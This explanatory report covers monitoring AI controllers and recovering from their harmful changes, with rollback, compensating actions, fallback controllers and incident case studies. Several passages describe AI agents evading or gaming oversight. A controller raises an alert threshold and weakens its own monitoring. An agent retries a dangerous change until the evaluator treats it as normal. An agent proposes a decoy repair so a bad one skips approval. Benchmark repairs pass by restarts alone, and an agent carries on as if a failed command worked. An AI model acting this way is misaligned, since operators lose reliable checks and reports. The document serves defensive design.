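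The faster a controller works, the more changes it makes before anyone notices a problem. If it makes 60 changes an hour and detection takes four hours, the operators have 240 changes to examine or undo. Examining them at five minutes each takes 20 hours, during which a controller left running would make another 1,200 changes. A binary search would need only eight tests, but it works only if the operators can restore and test the earlier states.

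The longer a harmful change takes to detect, the more likely it is that a second one will follow before anyone has found the first. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful, a controller makes 60 changes an hour, and detection takes four hours. The controller would make 240 more changes in that time, with about a 21% chance that at least one is harmful. At six changes an hour, it would make only 24, and the chance would fall to about 2%. Operators could therefore limit the controller's rate so that it makes no more changes during a typical detection delay than they could examine afterward.

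### When rollback can skip diagnosis

Operators can return a system to an earlier state without knowing what went wrong if they know when it was last healthy, can still get back to that state, and lose little by doing so. This is often the right first move. Suppose an outage costs 1,000 euros a minute, and finding and fixing the cause would take two hours and cost 120,000 euros. A rollback takes ten minutes and discards good changes worth 5,000 euros, so it costs 15,000 euros in total. Trying it first saves money on average if it has more than a one in eight chance of working.

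This calculation assumes that the rollback itself does no harm. Restoring the pump shop's database, for example, would erase the night's genuine orders. The rollback is also unlikely to work if the cause isn't among the recent changes, as with a cracked main, or if the system stays stuck after operators restore the old settings. And it may erase evidence needed for a later diagnosis, so operators should first copy the logs and the current state.

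### What to monitor

The most direct evidence of harm is in what users receive. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guide to running online services, recommends watching failed requests and slow responses. It ranks processor usage lower because a rise may not affect anyone. It also suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most, since noisy ones lead operators to ignore or switch off the monitoring.

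Operators need to measure performance as well as count errors. Borrill describes a type of connection inside computers that can fall back to less than a twelfth of its normal speed without reporting any error, so someone has to check the speed to find out. In the town, operators would likewise measure chlorine at the far taps even when no pump or valve has reported a fault.

Because of masking, operators also need to watch how hard the controller is working and how much capacity it has left. In the leaking main example, the pressure alarm sounded about 8 hours before dirty water could enter the pipes. An alarm set to sound when the pumps had used half their spare capacity would go off when the leak reached 5 units, about 36 hours before dirty water could enter. It would also go off on some evenings when demand was high, so the crew would have to compare the pumps' effort with normal use.

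Some of the sensors should be ones the AI controller cannot alter. The controller can weaken its own monitoring without intending to deceive anyone, for instance by raising the threshold of an important alert when asked to reduce nuisance alerts. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google separates making changes from evaluating them. One program makes a change, then continues or rolls back depending on a second program's evaluation. The second program evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and cannot alter any of the systems it evaluates.

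Even so, the program that makes the changes can influence the one that judges them. Google's judging program learns what is normal from past changes. If a user keeps retrying a dangerous change, the program eventually treats the danger as normal. Davidovič and Beyer expect people to retry less as they come to trust the verdicts. An AI agent might retry far more often than a person, which would make this weakness more serious.

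When an agent proposes changes to itself, a biased evaluator can lead it to accept harmful ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful. Each harmful change lowered the agent's true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overrated every change by 0.25, so it looked like a gain of 0.15. A rule that relied on the evaluator's scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. A second rule, which first measured the evaluator's bias against a more reliable reference, accepted none. However, with 5,000 cases for each measurement, it also rejected about a third of the good changes. The numbers were invented for the simulation, and Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent.

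Operators also need a record of changes that the controller can add to but not edit, or better, one that other equipment writes. A valve that reports its own position, for example, gives a time for each movement even if the controller's log is wrong or incomplete. Operators can then check which changes came just before the first bad reading. For software agents, Lonkar recommends recording the exact version that ran, when it started and stopped, how many users it reached, and, if someone rolled it back, why.

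### Staged rollout and its statistics

In a staged rollout, operators apply a change to a small part of the system and widen it only if that part stays healthy. Google says that new software and new configurations trigger most of its incidents. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests, releasing it to 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1% instead of 20%. Google advises measuring the old and new versions separately and comparing them, because a rise that small is hard to see in the total. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the team at the navigation app Waze that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is only a rough guide, because Google owns Waze and was promoting a tool for such releases.

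The comparison takes longer when the fault is small. Suppose the old version fails 0.1% of requests. The table shows how many requests each group needs if operators accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and want an 80% chance of noticing when the new one is worse. The last column assumes the new version receives 50 requests a minute.

| Error rate of the new version | Requests needed in each group | Time needed |
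|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | nearly 8 hours |
| 0.5% | about 2,900 | 1 hour |
| 1% | about 1,060 | 21 minutes |
| 20% | about 30 | under a minute |

The number of requests in the top row is large because errors are rare in both groups. In 23,500 requests, the old version would produce about 24 errors and the new one about 47. With smaller samples, that difference would often be hard to detect.

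A record with no failures can also be weak evidence of safety. A controller that makes 300 decisions without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, because at that rate it would have roughly a 5% chance of no failures in 300 decisions. The town's controller would need 25 hours to make that many decisions, and at a 1% failure rate it would make about three harmful ones every day.

Decisions made minutes apart on the same quiet night are also very similar, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 independent trials. Lonkar similarly warns against treating several test cases from one user's session as independent. He also warns against checking the results repeatedly with a test designed to be used once. With five evenly spaced checks, a 5% chance of a false alarm grows to about 14%.

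Google strongly advises running only one staged rollout at a time, because overlapping ones confuse the results. A controller that makes 60 changes an hour would have a minute for each. At 50 requests a minute, operators could notice a version that fails about one request in seven, but not one that fails one in a hundred. They therefore can't test every change a fast controller makes this way, but they could test the controller itself in stages, starting with one pump or one district, and repeat the process whenever its model or instructions change. Lonkar adds that an agent must not modify itself during the trial, since the operators would then be watching a different agent from the one they tested.

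### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives that AI had not made the decision to release the update.

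CrowdStrike already released Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it classed updates containing new detection rules as configuration, not code. Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers in one session.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in the definition of one type of rule and the 20 that Falcon's code supplied. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, as the rules in the tests and the four earlier releases did. One of the new rules checked for a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

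The program that checked the new rule before release also expected 21 inputs, so it contained the same mistake it should have caught. CrowdStrike had been reassured by four earlier successful releases, but none of them had used the part that failed. Four successes would have been weak evidence anyway, since a process that fails a third of the time will succeed four times in a row about one time in five.

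Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others kept restarting. According to Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message*, repairing a machine manually meant starting it in a restricted mode, sometimes typing in a recovery key for its encrypted disk, then finding and deleting the faulty file. Cable (2024), in *Windows resiliency*, reports that Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the problem. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and Meyers testified that most of the recovery came after that. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 29 July.

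Detection was fairly quick, so most of the recovery time went into restoring the machines. Restoration came far too late to undo the harm to some of the people affected. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, described grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not go through.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have contained this failure, because the crash was immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. Attackers move fast, and customers who wait for an update go without the latest protection, as Meyers pointed out to the committee. That is a good reason to keep the stages short, but this update only gathered data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm.

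Eric Swalwell, a member of the committee, noted that the security company Symantec had caused similar crashes in 2007 and then began releasing its updates in steps. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages, with a waiting period at each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft also announced a way to send repairs to machines that can't start. According to *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* (Miller, 2025), this works only once Microsoft has published a fix.

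### What staged rollout misses

Staged rollout works well for faults that appear quickly in the part that received the change. Google warns that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour may not reveal them. Other effects take longer to appear than any reasonable trial would last. Slower pumping might let sediment settle in the town's pipes over several months, and a program that corrupts one customer record in 100,000 could run for weeks before anyone opened a damaged one.

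Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose many servers share one database running at 90% of its capacity, and a new version makes each server send 20% more queries.

| Share of servers with the new version | Load on the shared database |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90.9% |
| 25% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 108% |

The first three stages could pass without a single error, and the last would overload the database for every server. Servers returned to the old version would also be affected if the rollback came too late to stop a retry storm. An operator who watched the database's spare capacity could have predicted the overload in the first stage, because if 5% of the servers add 0.9 points of load, all of them will add 18.

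Coupling also makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable. Google notes that a faulty change can harm the group that did not receive it. In the town, the valve change upset the chlorine in both districts, so neither could serve as a healthy baseline for the other. A single plant may have no second group, so its operators can only compare the plant before and after a change. Google calls this risky because something else may have changed in the meantime.

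Releasing a change in stages limits permanent harm but does not eliminate it. Whoever receives the change first bears the full effect of a mistake, and restoring the old configuration does not reverse an action outside the system, such as a payment. For agents that can take such actions, Lonkar suggests either running them in shadow mode, where they propose actions without carrying them out, or requiring approval for each action.

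### Early-warning signals

A system losing its margin of safety may recover more slowly from small disturbances before anything fails. The server from the retry storm could clear a backlog of 65 requests in 13 steps, because normal demand left it room for 5 extra requests a step. If demand gradually rises until there is room for only 1 extra request a step, clearing the same backlog takes 65 steps. Customers may not notice either delay, but the busier server is much closer to a self-sustaining failure.

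The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the theory and evidence for warning signs in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). They argued that systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets may recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, where a small further push moves the system into a different state.

The slowing makes ordinary readings vary more, as a simple model shows. Let x be the distance from normal. Suppose that at each step a fraction a of x remains and a new random shock is added, so the next value of x is a × x plus the shock. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of x is 1/(1 − a²), which grows as the system nears the tipping point and a rises towards 1.

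| a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Operators can look in the data they already have for readings that swing more widely and more closely resemble the reading before.

Experiments and historical records give the idea some support. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to push its food web into a new state, and watched a neighbouring lake for comparison. They found warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) applied the method to measurements from the western American grid before its blackout of August 1996 and reported that it showed the grid nearing instability. Weak damping is a form of slow recovery, and grid operators already watch for it.

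The main objection is that common indicators can raise false alarms and miss real transitions. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) calculated how often these errors occur and found that the rates can be severe even under favourable assumptions. They also pointed out that researchers who study only past collapses will find some warning patterns that arose by chance. Few tests measure how often the same patterns appeared in systems that stayed healthy.

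False alarms matter most when transitions are rare. Suppose an indicator triggers an alarm in 80% of the weeks before a transition and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and that one week in 500 comes before a transition. Only about 3% of the alarms would be real. A crew might reasonably stop responding to them, unless the response was easy, such as starting a spare pump for a day.

Missed transitions are the greater problem with AI controllers. The theory behind the warning signals assumes that a system drifts towards its tipping point slowly enough for the readings to change. A single wrong change can carry a healthy system straight past that point, and CrowdStrike's customers had no period of slow recovery to observe. The signals are better suited to detecting the effects of a controller that trims spare capacity a little each week to save money. In that case, operators don't have to wait for a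 chance disturbance. They can stop one pump for a minute every Monday, time how long the pressure takes to return, and compare the result with previous weeks.

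## Restoring a system after a harmful change

When operators notice a harmful change, the best repair is to put the system back exactly as it was. If they can't, they can take a new action that offsets the harm. If no such action exists, they have to rebuild what they lost.

### Checkpoint and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. The checkpoint has to be complete, and the controller must not be able to alter or delete it. Operators also have to keep it for longer than a fault can go unnoticed. A company that keeps seven daily backups can't use them to undo the damage from a fault that has been corrupting records for three weeks, because all seven copies contain the damage.

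A rollback discards the legitimate work done since the checkpoint. Suppose the pump shop takes 40 orders an hour, an agent damages its database just after 10:00, and the staff notice at 15:00. If the last backup is from 02:00, a rollback loses 13 hours of work, or 520 orders. With a checkpoint every hour, the shop loses about 200. Checkpoints every minute would hardly reduce that loss, because those 200 orders came in before anyone noticed the damage.

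To recover the 200 orders placed after the 10:00 checkpoint, the shop needs a record of them outside that checkpoint. In *Remediation*, a blog post about mistakes by AI agents, Vanlightly recommends methods that databases use, such as logging every operation before carrying it out. With such a log, the staff could restore the checkpoint and repeat the orders without the harmful change. This works only for orders that didn't depend on the change. If the agent had cut the price of a pump from 900 euros to 9, repeating an order at 900 would charge the customer a price they never accepted.

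A system can also match its earlier state exactly and still have lost data added since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and a colleague then stored a row in it. Deleting the table, the obvious way to undo its creation, also deleted the colleague's row. A check against the starting state would have passed. In a similar test with Git, the agent saved a version and a colleague then saved another. The command for going back one version removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

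An undo that first checked for later changes kept the colleague's work, and so did the merge program in the same researchers' file tests. The tests were small and used invented data, but the mistakes would be easy to make in a real system.

### Compensating actions

The pump shop can't roll back a bank transfer, because it controls only its own records. It can take a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets the earlier action without erasing it.

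The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way to do this in *Sagas* (1987). A database normally treats a job as a unit that either finishes completely or leaves no trace, and it may lock the data while the job runs. A job that lasts for hours would hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each finish separately, and writing a compensating step C for each one that might need it. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, so the full sequence is

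T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

At the pump shop, T₁ might reserve a pump, T₂ might charge the customer's card, and T₃ might book a courier. If no courier is available, C₂ refunds the card and C₁ releases the pump. The shop must have written these compensating steps in advance. It also needs a record of which steps finished and the details required to undo them, such as the payment number for a refund.

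Done properly, compensation reverses a change without bringing back the system's earlier state, so it keeps later work that a rollback would destroy. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of canceling an airline reservation. The system should subtract one from the current number of reservations, not write back the number from before the reservation, because other passengers may have booked since then.

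Other people can see and act on a system's steps before it compensates for them. If an order reserves the last pump and is later cancelled, another customer may already have bought a pump elsewhere. The compensating step can itself fail, for example if a refund is sent to a card account that the customer has closed. Some steps, such as sending a confidential report, have no compensating action, so a designer should put them last, after every step that might fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem also described going forward, where the system records its progress and finishes the remaining steps after a failure. That may be better when cancelling would do more harm than completing the job.

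### Rebuilding

Without a usable checkpoint or a compensating action, operators have to rebuild what they lost from whatever survives elsewhere, as Crane did when he reconstructed PocketOS's bookings from payment histories and emails. Rebuilding software requires the source code and a written description of the settings, while rebuilding a water network requires drawings, spare parts and people who can use them.

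Rebuilding is slow. Reconstructing 4,000 customer records at six minutes each would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Ten people could do it in a week if they all knew the records well enough. Any information that existed only in the damaged system is lost.

The rebuilt system may differ from the one that failed. An AI controller that has adjusted a water network every five minutes for two years may have compensated for worn pumps and blocked pipes that aren't shown on any drawing. Engineers who rebuild the network's settings from the drawings would lose those adjustments and might not know why the pressure was worse than before.

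### Rollback in AI agents

Many agents save checkpoints so that a long task doesn't have to start again after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action, though Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey. The paper examines 12 checkpoint systems and finds three boundaries for what a rollback restores.

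Some systems save only the agent's records, such as its conversation, its progress and the remaining steps. Others save the files it is working on. The broadest save a whole virtual computer, including its memory and running programs. None of them reverses effects on the outside world, such as sent emails or completed payments.

A rollback can restore every saved item correctly and still leave the system in a combination of states that never existed. Wu and colleagues describe five ways this can happen. To measure how often these occur, they ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of five checkpoint systems, for 1,735 runs in all. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for differences that could make the task fail or change its outcome.

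| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's notes record that a settings file passed its checks, but the file returns in its original, unchecked form | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combines different moments | The notes date from after a repair and the files from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent uses an old staff list and sends documents to someone who has left | 11.4% |
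| The agent repeats its work differently | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent loses its record of an outside effect | The agent requests a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

Saving more of the computer's state helped with some of these cases. The system that saved a whole virtual computer had no cases in the first two rows. All the cases in the second row came from the two systems that saved project files, because those systems could restore the files and the conversation to different moments. The systems also create checkpoints at different times, so the figures aren't a fair way to rank them.

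The 2.3% figure is probably too low for agents that do business tasks, because most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated rooms, and few had lasting effects on an outside service. The high rate for repeated work, though, includes runs in which a different result might have done no harm.

The wording of an agent's notes can also cause problems after a rollback. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in saved states whose meaning depended on the circumstances, and "now" was the most common. If an agent writes that a valve is safe to close now, and a rollback restores the note on a busier evening, "now" refers to a different time. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exact times and versions instead.

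### Effects outside the agent

An agent that makes a payment has to send it and record that it has done so. If the agent crashes after sending the payment but before recording it, a rollback leads it to pay twice. If it records the payment first and crashes before sending it, it never pays.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They tried both acting before recording the action and recording it before acting, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first led to a repeated action in 90 workflows, and recording first led to a skipped one in 93, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem. These figures don't predict how often such errors happen, because the researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment.

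A common solution is to attach a unique number to each payment request so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. The agent can also check whether an action took effect before repeating it. *UndoBench* (2026) tests a recovery method that does this. After an interrupted change to network traffic, the method looked up the current route, found that the change had already taken effect, and did not repeat it. After an interrupted chat alert, it could not find out whether the alert had been sent, so it did nothing. That avoids a duplicate, but a person still has to check whether the alert arrived.

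Research on undoing agents' outside effects is rare. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, 269 address how agents retrieve stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory, and according to the survey, undoing a completed payment or deletion is rarer still. Tallam's proposed architecture defines rollback as restoring a checkpoint and then compensating for every outside effect, but only where a compensating action is available.

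### Agents that repair systems under an undo rule

An agent that has made a mistake may be unable to repair it. Vanlightly retells the case of a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a computer, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its next commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. The user has since deleted the original post, so the details are hard to check. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to rely on people and systems outside the agent.

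*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents for repairing cloud services. One agent detects a failure, one diagnoses it and one repairs it. A fourth undoes failed repairs by working mechanically from a list of what changed instead of reasoning about the problem. Only one agent may change the system at a time.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the system's state and calculates a severity score:

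μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service commitments) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines).

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterwards than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

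In one of the paper's examples, a repair stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The score, where higher is worse, goes from 15 to 24 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the whole repair and the score returns to 15. Another repair takes the score from 15 to 22 to 11, and STRATUS keeps it because the score ends lower than it started. With this rule, the score never ends a repair higher than it started.

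STRATUS's guarantee holds only if an undo restores the earlier state exactly and nobody else changes the system during the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application stores its own data or interacts with outside services. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair, so customers still experience the minutes when the score is at 30. A fault that triggers no alert doesn't raise the score, so STRATUS could keep a repair that leaked data or hid a growing fault.

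STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents at repairing failures in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. However, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that repeatedly restarting programs could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault. They built 90 problems meant to be harder to cheat and ran each three times, with and without unrelated minor faults as distractions.

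| Agent and model | Repaired | Repaired, with distractions | Repaired and correctly diagnosed | Repaired and correctly diagnosed, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

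Clark and colleagues, several of whom also built STRATUS, credit the undo rule for the system's lead in the first column. The lead is only about three points, and Claude Code did much better once there were distractions. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the rule, since STRATUS repaired about half as many failures with Kimi K2.5. Newer models would probably do better than any of these.

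The results do support one argument for undo, that it lets an agent try repairs without knowing the cause. With Sonnet 4.6 and no distractions, STRATUS repaired 89.2% of failures it had diagnosed correctly and 61.5% of those it had not. It needed 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. But a successful repair after a wrong diagnosis would leave operators with a working system and a false explanation, and the fault could return. In the metastable failures, no agent identified both interacting causes.

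Other designs use reversibility to decide which repairs need a person. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each repair a confidence score of 1 − (B/Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r). B is the estimated extent of damage if the repair goes wrong, Bₘₐₓ is the largest such estimate among the repairs being considered, and r is how easily operators can undo that type of repair. Restoring old settings has an r of 0.90, and restarting a service has an r of 0.10. Repairs that score above a threshold run automatically.

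The score has a weakness because it compares each repair with the alternatives. Suppose a restart could affect 10,000 customers and the only other option could affect 100,000. The restart scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, but it would score 0.10 if the other option were not on the list. An agent could therefore make a bad repair look safe enough to run without approval by also proposing a much worse one.

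*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits agents to seven types of repair and requires explicit approval for any action that they can't safely reverse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that copy a network device's settings before changing them and restore the copy automatically if later checks fail. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so their reliability in live services is still uncertain.

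### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Undoing the latest change is often the right first step, but it made a disaster worse at the US trading firm Knight Capital, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order against the firm. No AI was involved.

Knight's order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and did not retest the function. In 2012 its programmers wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

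Knight copied the new code to its servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Copying in stages did not expose the mistake, because orders with the marker did not arrive until the new programme started on 1 August. Seven servers then handled those orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests.

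While the program was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers went back to the old code, which treated the marker as an instruction to run Power Peg, so all eight servers were now sending unwanted orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The staff's guess was reasonable, since the new code was the obvious recent change. But the old code had been safe only because no order carried the marker. The rollback restored the old software while orders still carried the marker, much as the outside world had changed in Wu and colleagues' study. If the staff had compared the eight servers first, they could have seen that only one was misbehaving.

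A rule like the one in STRATUS might have helped, because the flow of orders got worse after the rollback, which would have been a reason to restore the new code, but it could not have undone the trades. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses without any diagnosis, but the Commission found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. Knight had also missed an earlier warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

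### Fallback controllers

A town can't shut off its water supply for a day the way a trading firm can stop trading. If the water crew switches off the AI controller, something else has to run the pumps and dose the chlorine.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design for restoring a system, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, can take over, and a separate program determines when to switch. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

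The timing of the switch is the most important part of the design. The simple controller can recover the system only from some states, which engineers call its recovery region. The program has to switch from the complex controller to the simple one while the system is still in that region, and the system leaves it well before anything looks unsafe.

Suppose a tank in the invented town must hold at least 100 cubic metres to keep up the pressure. The simple controller needs half an hour to start the spare pumps, and residents can use up to 60 cubic metres an hour. The tank can lose 30 cubic metres in that time, so the recovery region starts at 130. The AI controller acts every five minutes, and the tank can lose another 5 cubic metres between checks, so the program should switch to the simple controller at 135. If it waited until the tank reached 100, the level could fall to 70.

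This protects the town whatever the AI's reasons were, so it works even with an opaque controller, and it gives the crew a stable system to investigate. But the calculation can be wrong if its assumptions are. If a burst main raised the outflow to 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank would lose 50 cubic metres before the pumps started, and switching at 135 would leave it at 85. Engineers can calculate a recovery region much more easily for a tank or an aircraft than for a market or a company's database, where they may not know which states are recoverable.

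The two controllers may also fail together if both read the same broken sensor or depend on the same data centre. After an AI has rearranged the town's valves over several years, the simple controller's settings may no longer fit the network. The operators can prevent this by forbidding any change that would take the network outside the range the simple controller can handle, though that gives up some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

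### Manual operation

On 23 December 2015, intruders in the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the intruders also damaged devices that carried commands to the substations. The control rooms could not close the breakers remotely, so crews went to the substations and closed them by hand.

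Kim Zetter (2016) reported in *Wired* that after the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, power returned within one to six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Experts told Zetter that recovery from a similar attack could be harder in the United States, because many grid control systems there have no manual backup.

The Ukrainian failure came from an attack that did not involve AI. But an AI that wrongly changed the settings of the same devices could leave control-room operators equally helpless, and crews could still close breakers by hand without knowing the cause. Manual operation restored power in Ukraine after the failure had stopped spreading. It could not have stopped the Iberian blackout, though, because the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first major trip, before anyone could have reached a substation.

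The number of people matters as much as their skill. If the town has 60 valves and a team needs 15 minutes to reset each one, including the drive, one team would take 15 hours. To finish within a recovery window of five hours, the town needs three teams available at one in the morning. Two of them would be idle on an ordinary night, so they could seem unnecessary to a manager who looks only at ordinary nights.

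### Keeping recovery possible

Staff lose the ability to run a system by hand if they never do it, so Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift. Drills also show whether the hand wheels still turn, the keys fit, and the crew's phones work without the town's power supply.

Backups need protection from the controller as well as from hardware faults. PocketOS's agent could delete the data and its backups in a single request. At least one copy should require different credentials, and preferably be held by another supplier, so that one mistake can't delete every copy. Vanlightly recommends backups that nobody can overwrite.

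Operators also have to regularly practice restoring a backup and time it, because a backup may still be useless when it's needed. A hospital with 8 terabytes of records needs about 11 hours to copy them at 200 megabytes a second. If its wards can manage on paper for only six hours, copying alone would take too long. Only a full test reveals the other delays, such as a missing password or a program that won't start until another one is running. The test should also check that recent legitimate records survived.

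Automatic rollback needs testing too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests an exercise with 20 harmful changes and 20 harmless ones. A system that rolls back 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the harmless ones catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly reverses 10% of the harmless ones. Making half the changes harmful is useful for a test, but that proportion is rare in practice. If only one change in 20 is harmful, the same system would make 45 correct rollbacks and 95 mistaken ones over 1,000 changes. Operators might accept that when a rollback does little damage, but not when each one discards hours of customers' orders.

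| Kind of change | What to arrange beforehand | How to restore | What is lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and settings | An earlier version, and a check that it suits today's inputs | Roll back | Good changes made since |
| Records in a database | Frequent checkpoints and a log, both out of the controller's reach | Restore, then repeat the good entries | Entries that depended on the mistake |
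| Payments and orders | A unique number for each request, and a written compensating step | Refund or cancel | Fees, and choices that customers have already made |
| Messages and published data | A delay or an approval before release | Send a correction and replace exposed passwords | The secrecy of anything people have read |
| Pumps, valves and breakers | A fallback controller, hand controls, spare parts and a practised crew | Switch controllers or work by hand | Service during the interruption |
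| Water, food and medicine | Time to test each batch before release | Recall it and warn people | The health of anyone already harmed |
| Handing control to an AI | The old equipment, and staff who still use it regularly | Return to the old method | The AI's savings while the old method runs |

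## How a local failure could become a catastrophe

Recovery usually depends on help from outside the failed system. Railway held a copy of PocketOS's data, and Microsoft assigned thousands of engineers to the machines that CrowdStrike's update had crashed. A failure that also disabled the outside help could become a catastrophe, meaning one that kills a very large number of people or leaves a society permanently unable to run itself.

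The argument that AI control could lead there has four steps:

1. Many vital systems come to use similar AI controllers.
2. People lose the ability to run those systems by hand.
3. One shock takes all the controllers outside the conditions they know.
4. The controllers fail together, faster than people can rebuild.

Suppose 300 towns buy the invented town's controller because it saves money, and the regional power grid adopts one with similar training. Over ten years the towns let their hand-operated valves rust and their experienced crews retire. Then a week of extreme cold bursts water pipes everywhere while households use record amounts of electricity for heating. None of the controllers was trained on a week like this, so they make similar mistakes. The water and power failures also make each other worse, because the pumps need power and the power stations need water.

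People can rebuild in time only if enough repair crews are free. Suppose it takes 40 crew-days to get one town's water running by hand, and each town has two crews, so a town working alone needs 20 days. If only one town fails, it can borrow 18 crews from its neighbours and finish in two days. If all 300 towns fail, none has crews to lend and each needs the full 20 days. With a week's supply of stored water, a single town could restore its water before the supply ran out, but if all 300 failed at once, many people could die.

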